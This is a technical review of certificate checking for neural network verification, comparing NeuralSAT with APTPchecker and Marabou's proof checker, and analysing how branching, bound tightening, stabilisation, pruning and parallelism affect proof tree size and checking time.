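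### Trusting the solver

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, 600 for the core algorithm and 200 for optimisations, compared with 20,000 lines in a leading verifier. Duong and colleagues have made the code public. The count excludes Gurobi, a far larger program that checks whether each leaf passes.

Gurobi works in floating point, and such solvers accept a solution that breaks a constraint by less than a small tolerance. A leaf with no solution can therefore appear to have one, which makes the checker reject a correct certificate. This is inconvenient but safe. Rounding or a bug can also make the solver report that a leaf has no solution when it does. This error is more dangerous because the checker would then certify a false verdict, and the certificate contains no arithmetic that could expose the mistake.

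APTP files don't include the bounds l and u, so the checker calculates its own, which must also be trusted. If the calculated u were smaller than a value that b can take, the constraint f ≤ a·u would exclude some real inputs, and the checker could miss a violation among them.

Duong and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness argument assumes a correct solver. They note that proof checkers commonly rely on a few external tools, such as theorem provers, and they suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. MILP solvers seem harder to trust than theorem provers, since many provers keep the part that users must trust small and exact, while MILP solvers are large programs built for speed. Using several solvers would help with a bug in one of them, but less with rounding errors if they all use floating point.

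The team also tested the checker's code with CrossHair, a tool that explores possible paths through a Python program. For this test they wrote a simplified version of about 100 lines, which left out the optimisations and replaced Gurobi's answer with a simple made-up condition. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before reaching its time limit, and its overall result was "unknown". The conditions listed in the paper require the checker to certify a tree exactly when every leaf passes. They do not cover the MILP encoding or the test for a complete tree.

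Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Picid*, criticise proofs that omit many details and leave the checker with a lot of computation. Their verifier, Picid, writes out the multipliers in Alethe, a standard proof format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an independent checker, then tests them with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Carcara has not been proved correct, but it does not depend on a floating-point solver.

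The two designs could be combined. When an LP solver refutes a leaf, it can supply a proof vector, which a separate program could test exactly. The certificate would stay small, and users would no longer need to trust the solver for that leaf. This would work for any leaf whose relaxation has no solution. If the solver has to search inside the leaf, it would need to supply a vector for every case it considers, along with evidence that the cases cover the whole leaf.

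### Comparison with Marabou

Duong and colleagues compared two complete pipelines, NeuralSAT with APTPchecker and Marabou with its own checker. They used 16 networks, eight fully connected with 64 to 3,072 neurons and eight convolutional with 320 to 3,920. (A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at many positions in an image.) For each network, they sampled local robustness properties at random until they had 25 with an UNSAT verdict, which gave 400 problems. Each pipeline had 1,000 seconds per problem to verify the property, write the certificate and check it.

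| Pipeline | Fully connected (of 200) | Convolutional (of 200) | Total (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT and APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou and its checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

This is a large practical difference for someone who needs a certified result, but it is weak evidence about how long checking takes, because the time limit also covers verification. If Marabou runs out of time during the search, there is no certificate to check, and the problem counts as a failure for the pipeline. A faster verifier would have produced a similar gap even if the two checkers were equally fast.

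The choice of problems may also have favoured NeuralSAT. The benchmark contains only problems that at least one verifier could solve, because the team needed a verifier's proof to know that a property holds. It excludes the ACAS Xu networks, on which Isac and colleagues made their first measurements, because verifiers could solve those without splitting on neurons. It also excludes residual networks, which APTPchecker does not yet support. The total of 363 is for APTPchecker's core algorithm plus its optimisations.

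Other results separate checking from verification more clearly. The team ran NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN in two configurations each, and these verified between 337 and 400 of the problems. APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the resulting certificates within the time limit. There is no comparable figure for Marabou's checker.

The counts of 363 and 70 come from the version of the paper that the team submitted for anonymous review, and the final counts may differ. The slides from the conference replace them with a more direct comparison. For 54 problems that Marabou had verified, Duong and colleagues extracted APTP certificates and timed both checkers. The slides give Marabou's checker a mean of 4 seconds and a median of 204, which is impossible, since at least half of the times would have to be 204 seconds or more. The two headings are almost certainly swapped. With that correction,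 the times in seconds are:

| Checker | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 | 204 | 785 |
| APTPchecker | 3 | 9 | 38 |

On a typical problem the two checkers took about the same time, but on the slowest ones APTPchecker was roughly 20 times faster. This is surprising because Marabou's checker only multiplies and adds, while APTPchecker has to solve every leaf it checks. One possible reason is that Marabou's certificates contain many lemmas, all of which its checker must process. APTPchecker can also skip some leaves and divide the rest among processors, and the test machine had 64 cores.

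The result also depends on which version of Marabou's checker the team ran. The submitted paper cites the Imandra checker as its baseline, which was more than 100 times slower than the C++ checker in Desmartin and colleagues' tests. If the team ran the Imandra version, its exact arithmetic and slow data structures could account for the whole difference. Marabou could also verify all 54 problems, so they are probably among the easier ones in the benchmark. A fairer test would use Marabou's C++ checker and give both checkers the same trees and number of cores.

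## How the search sets the number and difficulty of leaves

The verifier's search determines the proof tree before the checker starts. The tree's shape depends on how tightly the verifier bounds the neurons, which neurons it splits, and how much effort it spends on a branch before splitting it. The order in which it visits branches matters less.

### How tight the bounds are

In the toy network from the first section, tighter starting bounds removed both splits and left a tree with a single leaf. A verifier can obtain such bounds by bound propagation, which carries bounds forward one layer at a time. For example, because b1 is at least 1, b2 is at most −2.

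In its simplest form, bound propagation treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same inputs, so the bounds tend to get looser with depth. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduced NeuralSAT with a small network that shows the problem:

p = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, q = x1 + x2 − 1, y = −ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) − 1.

The inputs range over x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [−2, 2], and the property is that y is never positive. Simple propagation gives p in [−0.5, 2.5] and q in [−4, 2]. These bounds allow ReLU(p) = 0 and ReLU(q) = 2 at the same time, which would make y = 1. No input produces both, because q reaches 2 only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where p is 1.5. NeuralSAT's first bound on y in this example is also 1, so it has to split.

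A tighter method keeps the linear equations and replaces each undecided ReLU with three linear inequalities. For a neuron with bounds l ≤ b ≤ u, where l is negative and u is positive, they are:

- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of f against b, these inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU. They allow some values of f that are too high but none that are too low. The error is largest at b = 0, where f can be too high by −l·u/(u − l). In the example, an LP solver that maximises y under these inequalities returns 0, which proves the property without any split.

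The triangle is the tightest linear relaxation of a single ReLU considered alone. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, added inequalities that link two or three neurons. They used these only to compute Marabou's initial bounds, before any split, and only for a few selected neurons. On 272 robustness queries for networks with piecewise-linear activations, Marabou solved 245 with the extra inequalities and 174 without them. The largest gain was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. When they added inequalities for nearly every neuron, Marabou solved only 40 of the 272 queries, because computing the bounds took too long.

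The extra work also slowed Marabou down on many easy queries. The results suggest that better initial bounds make the trees much smaller on hard queries, but Shmuel and Katz report solved queries and running times, not tree sizes. Their counts of solved queries also combine SAT and UNSAT verdicts.

A smaller tree does not always make a certificate faster to check. Marabou's certificates must include a proof for every bound a leaf relies on, and none of the five lemma rules can justify an inequality that links several neurons. With APTP, the checker has to find equally good bounds itself or search through more cases. Tight bounds in the verifier can therefore produce a certificate with fewer leaves, each of which takes longer to check.

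### Which neuron to split

Splitting a neuron removes the error that its triangle introduces, because neither of the two resulting problems needs an approximation for that neuron (*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, 2025). How much this helps depends on the neuron.

Suppose the verifier starts the toy query with the loose bounds from the first section and again sets undecided ReLUs aside. Splitting the first neuron first produced three leaves. If the verifier splits the second neuron first, the inactive case gives y = 0. The active case gives y = b2 = −2·f1, which cannot be positive because f1 is at least 0. Both cases close immediately, so the tree has two leaves.

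A poor choice of split adds more leaves near the root. If a split doesn't help refute either half, the verifier builds much the same subtree twice. Such a split can double the number of leaves if it is at the root, but adds only one if it is just above a leaf.

Trying every split in full would be too slow, so verifiers estimate its effect. BaBSR, a widely used rule that Rudy Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in three steps:

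1. List the unstable neurons on the current branch, with their bounds.
2. For each neuron, use a cheap approximation to estimate how much a split would tighten the bound on the network's output. The estimate draws on the neuron's bounds and the biases (added constants) of earlier layers.
3. Split the neuron with the highest score.

A simplified score for the toy network multiplies the triangle's largest error by the neuron's effect on the output. The second neuron has bounds of −8 and 8, so f2 can be too high by 8·8/16 = 4. All of that error reaches y, so the neuron scores 4. For the first neuron, f1 can be too high by 4·4/8 = 2, but a higher f1 lowers b2 and therefore y. This error cannot create a false violation, so the neuron scores 0. The rule picks the second neuron, which leads to the two-leaf tree.

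Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) shortlists neurons by their BaBSR scores, then tries both phases of each candidate, recomputes the bounds and picks the neuron with the best result. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuralSAT used FSB in its 2023 version and that α,β-CROWN uses it now.

Davis and colleagues extend the idea by simulating two levels of splits instead of one. Because this is expensive, they do it only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice does the most damage. Their version for Marabou counts how many other neurons each half of a split would settle. If the halves settle m and n neurons, the score for one level is

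m·n/(m + n + 1).

This formula gives higher scores to balanced splits, which also need fewer leaves in the worst case. A split that settles 9 neurons in one half and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that settles 5 in each scores about 2.3. With u unstable neurons before the split, the two halves can need up to 2^(u−1−m) and 2^(u−1−n) leaves. The unbalanced split can therefore lead to about eight times as many leaves as the balanced one, even though both settle ten neurons in total.

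Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with FSB in α,β-CROWN on UNSAT queries that needed branching. Lookahead solved 413 and FSB 411, and the average speedup from lookahead was 15% to 24%, depending on the benchmark. Since lookahead itself takes time, the speedup probably came from smaller trees, but they do not report tree sizes. In Marabou, lookahead cut the solving time of one hard query from 538 seconds to 66, including 7 seconds for lookahead itself. If the rest of the search processed branches at the same rate as without lookahead, it covered about a ninth as many. On an easy query, lookahead raised the time from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

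Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, come closer to measuring tree size. They trained a branching rule by reinforcement learning and compared it with three existing rules in Marabou, using the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Polarity prefers neurons whose bounds are evenly balanced around zero, and Pseudo-Impact uses the measured effect of earlier splits. All four runs used Pseudo-Impact for the first three levels of the tree, so the differences come from deeper splits. The evaluation covered 170 safety queries and 2,970 robustness queries, with a one-hour limit for each:

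| Rule | Safety: UNSAT | Safety: timeouts | Safety: average iterations | Robustness: UNSAT | Robustness: timeouts | Robustness: average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 105 | 23 | 839,000 | 2,595 | 122 | 236,000 |
| Polarity | 103 | 27 | 795,000 | 2,574 | 144 | 223,000 |
| BaBSR | 104 | 25 | 779,000 | 2,550 | 176 | 266,000 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 84 | 63 | 1,184,000 | 2,319 | 563 | 733,000 |

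On average, Pseudo-Impact needed about three times as many iterations as the other rules on the robustness queries, and about one and a half times as many on the safety queries. The other three rules were much closer to one another. An iteration is one pass through Marabou's main loop, not a leaf. The averages include runs that returned SAT and runs that hit the time limit. A run that times out stops adding iterations, so the averages probably understate how many iterations the rules with the most timeouts need.

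The learned rule solved the most queries but did not need the fewest iterations, although its training penalised large subtrees directly. The penalty for each split was the number of splits in the finished subtree divided by the largest possible number, 2^k − 1, where k is the number of undecided neurons. This division may explain the result, because it makes the penalties near the root too small to distinguish good splits from bad ones reliably. With 50 undecided neurons, even a subtree with a million splits gets a penalty of about one billionth.

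### How much effort to spend before splitting

When a verifier's first attempt to close a branch fails, it can either split the branch or try a stronger method. Trying a stronger method usually results in fewer leaves.

At each branch, NeuralSAT first gives an LP solver the linear constraints, then tightens the input bounds and propagates them through the network. It also fixes the phase of any neuron whose new bounds allow only one. In the example with p and q, NeuralSAT splits q. If q is inactive, y is at most −1 and the branch closes. If q is active, x1 + x2 is at least 1, so x2 is at least 0 and p is at least 0.5. NeuralSAT therefore fixes p as active without splitting it, and the LP solver then closes the branch.

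The resulting tree has two leaves, one for each phase of q. Its APTP certificate lists only q's phase, so p is still undecided when the checker builds its MILP. Here the solver can close the leaf without trying both phases of p, but on a large network it may have to repeat a lot of the verifier's reasoning.

Later versions of NeuralSAT do more work before splitting. In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer describe a stabilisation step that solves MILPs to find out whether a neuron can change phase at all. For small fully connected networks, the tool now also tries to solve the entire query as one MILP before it starts branching. The team attributes to this change an increase from 378 to 411 in the number of properties verified on a benchmark of language-processing networks. In APTP, a property verified with a single MILP would have a single-leaf certificate, which leaves all the work to the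 checker.

Lookahead can also fix neurons' phases before a split. When Marabou simulates both phases of one neuron, any bound on another neuron that holds in both cases also holds before the split. In Davis and colleagues' tests, this reduced average solving time from 148 to 115 seconds on a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, but had no clear benefit on a second benchmark. A certificate would have to prove such a bound separately for each case, which Marabou's lemma rules do not support.

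α,β-CROWN relies more heavily on fast bound propagation on graphics processors. This makes each branch cheap to test, so the tool can afford to split more often. NeuralSAT uses similar bounds and the same branching rule but adds the LP and MILP steps, which may be the main reason its trees are smaller. It also learns from refuted branches and can restart its search.

Both the choice of tool and its settings matter. Duong and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN's competition entry changed an average of ten parameters per benchmark. On the computer-systems benchmark, the tool verified 8 of 194 properties with its default settings and all 194 after tuning. Two α,β-CROWN certificates for the same query, produced with different settings, could therefore differ considerably.

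### In what order to explore branches

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a violation, so visiting the most promising branches first saves time. An UNSAT proof, however, has to close every branch, whatever the order. If the branching rule depends only on the current branch, each branch always splits the same way, and every order produces the same tree.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, tested the effect of the order in which branches are explored, keeping the branching rule and bounding method fixed. Their tool, ABONN, prioritizes deep branches whose bounds are furthest from ruling out a violation. It also spends some time on neglected branches in case these estimates are wrong. On one image-recognition network, ABONN solved 106 of 115 queries, while the same verifier solved 27 when it explored branches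 level by level.

The team separated violated from verified properties on two networks. On the smaller one, ABONN found violations faster than the baseline but took about as long to verify properties, as the argument predicts. On the larger one, it was faster at both. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the exploration order improved the branching rule's choices, so ABONN needed fewer branches. That is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, in which the rule uses only the phases fixed on the current branch. The implementation may use other information, or the time difference may have another cause. The number of branches in these runs would help settle the question, but the paper does not give it.

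The order in which a verifier explores branches can change the size of the UNSAT tree for the same query if the verifier carries information from one branch to another. Verifiers do this when they use Pseudo-Impact, whose scores depend on earlier splits, or when they learn from refuted branches.

### Few hard leaves or many easy ones

Suppose a leaf has u unstable neurons, so its MILP solver may have to try up to 2^u cases. If the verifier instead splits d more levels below this leaf, it creates up to 2^d leaves with u − d unstable neurons each. The total number of cases is then

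2^d · 2^(u−d) = 2^u,

exactly as before. In the worst case, splitting only moves the search from the checker's solver into the certificate.

The total falls if each split also tightens the bounds enough to settle other neurons. If it settles s of them, each leaf has u − d − s·d unstable neurons, and the total is 2^(u−s·d) cases. But every leaf also has a fixed cost, because the checker has to set up the problem and solve at least one LP. If the fixed cost is c seconds per leaf and each case takes t seconds, the checking time is at most

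c·2^d + t·2^(u−s·d).

More splits increase the first term and, if s is positive, reduce the second. The table shows the effect with invented values of 20 unstable neurons, a fixed 50 milliseconds per leaf and 1 millisecond per case.

| Levels of splits | Leaves | Time if splits settle no other neurons | Time if each split settles one other neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,049 s | 1,049 s |
| 4 | 16 | 1,049 s | 66 s |
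| 7 | 128 | 1,055 s | 15 s |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,100 s | 52 s |

More leaves only add overhead when splitting on a neuron settles no others. When each split also settles one other neuron, the best tree has 128 leaves, and a tree split until every leaf is an LP takes more than three times as long to check.

Parallel checking is another reason to split. With six levels of splits and no tightening, the same example has 64 leaves and takes 1,052 seconds in total. On 64 processors, this would take about 16 seconds if the leaves are equally hard. A MILP solver can also use several processors on a single leaf, but separate leaves are easier to distribute among processors because they are independent.

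Marabou's certificates do not allow the same choice, because a proof vector cannot refute a leaf that still needs a case analysis. Marabou has to keep splitting or adding lemmas until the linear constraints alone are infeasible. Each leaf is then quick to check, and having fewer leaves generally reduces the total work unless they require many extra lemmas.

The worst-case count is a poor predictor of how long a leaf takes to check. Duong and colleagues found an average of 601 unstable neurons per leaf problem in NeuralSAT's certificates. Trying all 2^601 combinations would be impossible, yet their checker confirmed most of the certificates within 1,000 seconds, so Gurobi must have refuted most leaves after considering very few cases. The tightness of a leaf's LP relaxation can therefore matter more than its number of unstable neurons.

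### Trees from NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN

Duong and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on their 400 robustness problems, using the best-performing configuration of each verifier.

| Verifier | Leaves per tree, mean | Leaves per tree, median | Unstable neurons per leaf problem, mean | Unstable neurons per leaf problem, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

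NeuralSAT produced fewer leaves than α,β-CROWN, and its leaves had more unstable neurons on average, which fits its greater effort before each split. However, the extra splits in α,β-CROWN's trees explain little of the difference in unstable neurons. In a balanced tree with 95 leaves, each leaf is about seven splits deep, compared with about eight in a tree with 230. Even if both trees were as lopsided as possible, their average depths would differ by only about 70 splits, while the average numbers of unstable neurons differ by 187.

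Tighter bounds after each split could account for some of the rest, and so could the mix of networks. Duong and colleagues' histograms of leaf difficulty count individual leaves. If the averages in the table do too, a problem with 1,000 leaves has 1,000 times the weight of a problem with one. α,β-CROWN's average would then be lower if it produced most of its leaves on the smaller networks, even if its leaves were no easier on any given problem. Its median of 179, far below its mean of 414, is consistent with this explanation.

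The two verifiers may also have solved different problems, since the number verified ranged from 337 to 400 across the team's four configurations. A tool that solves more of the hard problems will probably have a larger average tree size. The table cannot show which search choice caused the difference, because its rows don't come from an experiment that changed only one part of the search.

The paper's histogram of tree sizes shows that checking can fail because of either the number or the difficulty of leaves. Most trees had fewer than 2,000 leaves, 17 had more, and the largest had over 10,000. The checker also failed on some small trees, which Duong and colleagues attribute to hard MILPs at the leaves. Leaf problems from convolutional networks were consistently larger than those from fully connected ones, and failures were more common among leaves with many unstable neurons.

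These trees cannot be the same set as those in NeuralSAT's row of the table. The 17 largest alone would bring the average over 400 problems to at least 105 leaves, but the table gives 95. The row is for a configuration marked "S", which apparently means stabilisation was on, and the histogram may show NeuralSAT without it. The table may also count only the leaves that remained after the checker's optimisations.

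The difference in tree shape had only a limited effect on whether checking succeeded, since APTPchecker confirmed at least 93.7% of the certificates from every configuration. That percentage is a poor measure of checking time, because a certificate that takes 2 seconds to check counts the same as one that takes 900. Duong and colleagues plot running times for each configuration but do not list average checking times, so it is unclear which verifier's certificates took less time to check.

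One suggestion is that NeuralSAT could produce larger trees with simpler leaves, which would make parallel checking more effective. A direct test would be to run NeuralSAT on a fixed set of UNSAT queries, vary only how much effort it spends before splitting, and time the checker on each resulting tree.

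## How a checker reduces and divides the work

Before solving the leaf problems, APTPchecker simplifies them by fixing the phases of as many neurons as it can (stabilisation). During the check, it tries to refute several leaves at once through a common ancestor (pruning), and it spreads the remaining leaves over several processors.

### Fixing neurons before the first leaf

A leaf problem has a 0/1 variable for every neuron whose phase is not yet fixed. Some of these neurons look unstable only because the checker's first bounds are loose. Stabilisation computes tighter bounds to find them. If a neuron's input b is never below 0 in the input region, the neuron is always active, and the checker can replace its inequalities and its 0/1 variable with the equation f = b, where f is the neuron's output. If b is never above 0, the equation is f = 0.

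Duong and colleagues run stabilisation once per certificate, while the checker builds its MILP:

1. Start with the constraints on the network's inputs.
2. Add the network's layers in order, using a fast approximation to bound each neuron.
3. List the neurons whose bounds still allow both phases.
4. For these neurons, use the solver to tighten the lower or upper bound, and fix the phase of any neuron that turns out to be stable.

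The method comes from VeriStable, a verifier that Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. VeriStable starts with the neurons that have a bound close to zero, since a small improvement may be enough to make them stable. For each neuron, it first tightens whichever bound is closer to zero, and it tightens the other only if the neuron is still unstable.

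The VeriStable paper gives an example network with two inputs and two layers of two ReLUs each. In the second layer, one neuron starts with bounds of −0.16 and 0.9. The lower bound is nearer to zero, and the solver raises it to 0, so the neuron is always active. The other neuron starts with bounds of −0.42 and 0.16. The solver lowers the upper bound only to 0.09 and then raises the lower bound to −0.3, so this neuron stays unstable. Both first-layer neurons also stay unstable because their simple bounds were already exact, as their inputs are weighted sums of coordinates that range over a box.

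Tightening the bounds helps even when a neuron stays unstable. The LP relaxation of the checker's ReLU encoding is the triangle from the previous section, whose largest error is −l·u/(u − l). For the neuron that stayed unstable, this error falls from about 0.116 to 0.069, which makes the solver more likely to refute a leaf without trying both phases.

Stabilisation can also rule out whole leaves. In the toy network from the first section, b1 is at least 1 for every permitted input, so the first neuron is always active. The leaf (< N_1 0) requires it to be inactive, which is a contradiction. Whenever the verifier split a neuron that the checker can show to be stable, every leaf on one side of that split is impossible for the same reason.

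The checker solves up to two optimisation problems per unstable neuron to compute the bounds. With 500 unstable neurons, it might call the solver 1,000 times before it reaches the first leaf, and many trees have fewer than 1,000 leaves. This is worthwhile if the leaves are hard to check, because they all use the same bounds. But if rounding makes a bound too tight, it would exclude real inputs at every leaf.

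### Refuting a parent instead of its leaves

Pruning starts from a leaf that the checker has just refuted. The checker removes the last split on that leaf's path, which leaves the parent's constraints, and tries to refute the parent. If it succeeds, it can skip the leaf's sibling and any leaves below the sibling, because they have all the parent's constraints and at least one more. It then moves up another level and tries again, until it meets a stopping criterion.

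Duong and colleagues do not specify that criterion, but it has a large effect on checking time. The MILP describes the network exactly, so in a correct certificate it has no solution at any node of the tree, including the root. Rounding errors aside, an attempt to refute an ancestor can therefore fail only by taking too long. Refuting the root means verifying the whole network without any splits, so the checker must limit the time it spends or the number of levels it climbs.

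A single step up the tree usually saves nothing. Without pruning, a pair of sibling leaves takes two solver calls. With pruning, it also takes two, one for the first leaf and one for the parent. The savings come from climbing further. In a balanced tree, climbing h levels takes 1 + h calls and covers 2^h leaves:

| Levels climbed | Solver calls with pruning | Leaves covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
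| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |

These calls can get harder further up the tree, though, because each step up frees the phase of at least one more neuron, which can double the number of cases the solver has to consider. An attempt that reaches the limit is wasted, since the checker still has to solve the leaves it tried to skip.

The toy certificate shows how pruning can add work. Suppose the checker has just refuted the leaf with both neurons active. The parent fixes only the first neuron. With the loose bounds of −8 and 8 on b2, the parent's LP relaxation has a solution at a2 = 0.25, so the solver has to try a2 = 0 and a2 = 1. The case a2 = 1 is the leaf the checker has already refuted, and a2 = 0 is the sibling that pruning should have skipped. After stabilisation, however, the second neuron is always inactive, so a2 is no longer in the model. The solver can then refute the parent and later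 the root without trying any cases.

Large trees may contain many ancestors that are easy to refute, because verifiers often split a branch after a fast but crude bounding method fails on it. A slower, more precise MILP solver may refute the same branch without the split. Checking ancestors this way should help most with verifiers that rely on fast, crude bounds and split often.

Pruning also adds to the code that users have to trust. APTPchecker confirms that the tree is complete before it checks the leaves. If a bug in the pruning code later removed the wrong part of the tree, that test would not catch it, and the checker could certify a false verdict.

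### What the two optimisations achieved

Duong and colleagues tested stabilisation and pruning on NeuralSAT's certificates for their 400 robustness problems. The 1,000-second limit again covered both verification and checking. The table shows the gain over the core algorithm. The last column is an estimate that assumes the percentages refer to all 400 problems and that the version with both optimisations is the one that solved 363.

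| Checker | Gain in problems solved | Approximate number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Core algorithm | – | 249 |
| With pruning | 5% | 261 |
| With stabilisation | 36% | 338 |
| With both | 46% | 363 |

Stabilisation accounts for most of the improvement. The small gain from pruning alone is consistent with the toy example, in which the parent was no easier to check than the leaves it replaced.

The two methods together give a gain of 46%, more than the 41% sum of their separate gains. Duong and colleagues conclude that each method makes the other more effective. This is plausible because stabilisation removes 0/1 variables from the ancestors as well as from the leaves, so the checker can climb further before it reaches its limit.

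The time limit could produce the same pattern without any such interaction. Suppose a certificate takes 2,500 seconds to check, and each optimisation would halve that time. Either one alone reduces it to 1,250 seconds, which is still over the limit, but both together reduce it to 625 seconds, which is within it. Neither optimisation alone would add this problem to the number solved, even though their effects are independent. The difference between 41% and 46% is also only about 12 problems, so it is weak evidence of an interaction. The checking times for individual problems would be more informative than the number solved.

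With both optimisations, the checker had fewer than 1,000 leaf problems to solve for every certificate, down from a maximum of more than 10,000. The number of unstable neurons per leaf problem fell below 2,000, and its most common value dropped from about 400 to about 100. Duong and colleagues show these distributions only for the core algorithm and for the version with both optimisations, so it is unclear how much of the drop in leaf problems is due to pruning.

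The lower count probably helps mainly because fewer open neurons and tighter bounds make the relaxation tighter, so the solver can rule out large groups of phase combinations at once.

### Dividing the leaves among processors

The leaves of an APTP certificate are independent, so separate processors can check them. Proofs from SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true, are often harder to divide because they are usually long sequences of steps that build on earlier ones. *Scalable Proof Producing Multi-Threaded SAT Solving with Gimsatul* (2022) reports that checking the proofs from a multi-threaded solver took 10 hours or more, and that parallel checking is easier if the format records which earlier steps each step depends on.

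Independence does not guarantee a proportional speedup. Let W be the total time needed to solve all the leaves one after another, and let t be the time for the hardest leaf. In T seconds, k workers can do at most k·T seconds of work, so T is at least W/k. If only one worker handles each leaf, T is also at least t. The checking time therefore satisfies

T ≥ max(W/k, t).

Once k reaches W/t, more workers cannot lower this limit.

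A simple schedule comes reasonably close to it. Whenever a worker is free, it takes any leaf that nobody has started. Suppose the last leaf to finish takes s seconds. All k workers were busy until it started, and they had at most W − s seconds of other work to do, so it started no later than (W − s)/k. It therefore finishes by

W/k + s·(1 − 1/k),

which is always less than twice the lower limit. This ignores the time needed to start the workers and give each one a copy of the model.

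The following example uses invented numbers. Two verifiers produce different certificates for the same query. Tree A has 20 leaves, of which one takes 100 seconds and the other 19 take 10 seconds each, for a total of 290 seconds. Tree B has 200 leaves that take 3 seconds each, for a total of 600 seconds. The best possible checking times are:

| Workers | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 s | 600 s |
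| 4 | 100 s | 150 s |
| 16 | 100 s | 39 s |
| 64 | 100 s | 12 s |

Checking Tree B takes about twice as long as checking Tree A on one worker, but about an eighth as long on 64. Using more than three workers doesn't make Tree A any faster to check, because one worker spends 100 seconds on the hard leaf while the other two finish everything else.

Checking time also depends on the order in which workers take the leaves. With four workers, checking Tree A takes 100 seconds if a worker starts the hard leaf early enough, but 140 seconds if a worker starts it last. A checker cannot determine in advance which leaf will be slowest, and the number of unstable neurons is only a rough guide to a leaf's checking time.

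To reduce the delay from a single hard leaf, a checker can run Gurobi on that leaf's MILP with several processors, although the speedup is hard to predict. The checker could also split the leaf by choosing an undecided neuron and checking each of its two phases as a separate problem. Duong and colleagues do not describe this splitting, but it would let a checker adapt any verifier's tree to the number of processors available.

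Splitting a leaf in this way is the opposite of pruning, which replaces several easy problems with a harder one. The best choice depends on the number of workers. If pruning could replace eight of Tree B's leaves, which take 24 seconds of work, with one 15-second problem, it would save 9 seconds on one worker. On 64 workers, it would raise the checking time from 12 seconds to at least 15. Pruning also skips less work when several workers check neighbouring leaves at the same time, since one worker may finish the sibling before another refutes the parent.

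APTPchecker's results also depend on the number of processor cores. If the work divides evenly, the test machine's 64 cores can do almost 18 hours of single-core work within the 1,000-second limit. A certificate that needs that much work would take more than two hours on a machine with eight similar cores, so some of the 363 solved problems might count as failures on an ordinary computer.

The speedup APTPchecker gets from parallel checking is unknown. Duong and colleagues do not report checking times for different numbers of cores, and their comparison of optimisations has no version with parallel checking turned off. Isac and colleagues later tested parallel workers for producing proofs, but not for checking them. A useful first measurement would be the solving time of every leaf in a single run, which would give W and t, and therefore the lower limit on checking time for any number of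 workers.

### Work that the checker still repeats

Duong and colleagues describe two ways to make the checker scale better, one of which is to run stabilisation on parts of the tree rather than once for the whole tree. A neuron that is unstable over the full input region may be stable once a few splits have narrowed that region.

In the network with neurons p and q from the previous section, for example, p ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 over the whole input region. These bounds are exact, so tightening cannot fix p's phase. On the branch where q is active, p is at least 0.5, so stabilisation there would fix p as active and remove its 0/1 variable.

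VeriStable already works this way during verification, since it can repeat stabilisation for each set of phases it explores. This, together with parallel search and restarts, let it solve 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT on a benchmark of hard queries. That result is weak evidence about checking, because a verifier can use a newly fixed neuron to avoid future splits, but a checker receives a tree that already contains its splits.

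Running stabilisation at every node would take a lot of computation, as each run may involve hundreds of optimisation problems. Dividing the tree into subtrees and running stabilisation once at the top of each would take less. With 64 subtrees in a balanced tree, each run would start with six phases already fixed, and separate workers could do the runs in parallel. But subtrees can differ greatly in difficulty. If one worker has to finish a whole subtree alone, t in the lower limit becomes the time for the hardest subtree rather than the hardest leaf. Using several times more subtrees than workers would reduce this problem but require more stabilisation runs.

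The other improvement is incremental solving, in which a solver reuses work from one problem on the next. Two sibling leaves that are 13 splits deep share 12 phases and differ only in the last one. Any bound derived without that last phase is valid for both leaves, but APTPchecker solves each leaf separately and may have to derive the bound twice. Duong and colleagues write that solvers such as Gurobi do not support incremental solving, but they expect newer frameworks to make it possible. Incremental solving would work best if each worker checked neighbouring leaves in sequence, which is another reason to assign workers whole subtrees rather than individual leaves.

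## Removing stored bounds that the proof does not use

Marabou's certificate already contains the arithmetic for every leaf, so its checker has no leaf problems to simplify. The checker's work depends mainly on how many proof vectors the verifier stores. Most of these vectors belong to lemmas, the tighter bounds that Marabou derives from a ReLU during the search, and many of those lemmas are unused in the final proof.

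### Why lemmas pile up

When an ordinary bound improves, Marabou can overwrite the vector that justified the old one. Lemmas are harder to discard. In the design that Isac and colleagues introduced in 2022, later vectors can start from a lemma's bound as well as from the bounds in the query and the splits, so deleting a lemma would remove the justification for every later vector that used its bound.

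When Marabou derives a lemma, there is also no way to tell whether a refutation will need it, so the original design immediately stores every lemma with a full vector. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues found that this produced an average of 302,021 vectors per UNSAT query on the ACAS Xu networks. If the trees had about 13,000 leaves on average, as in the 2022 experiment, about 4% of the vectors belonged to leaves. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different versions of Marabou and solved different sets of queries.

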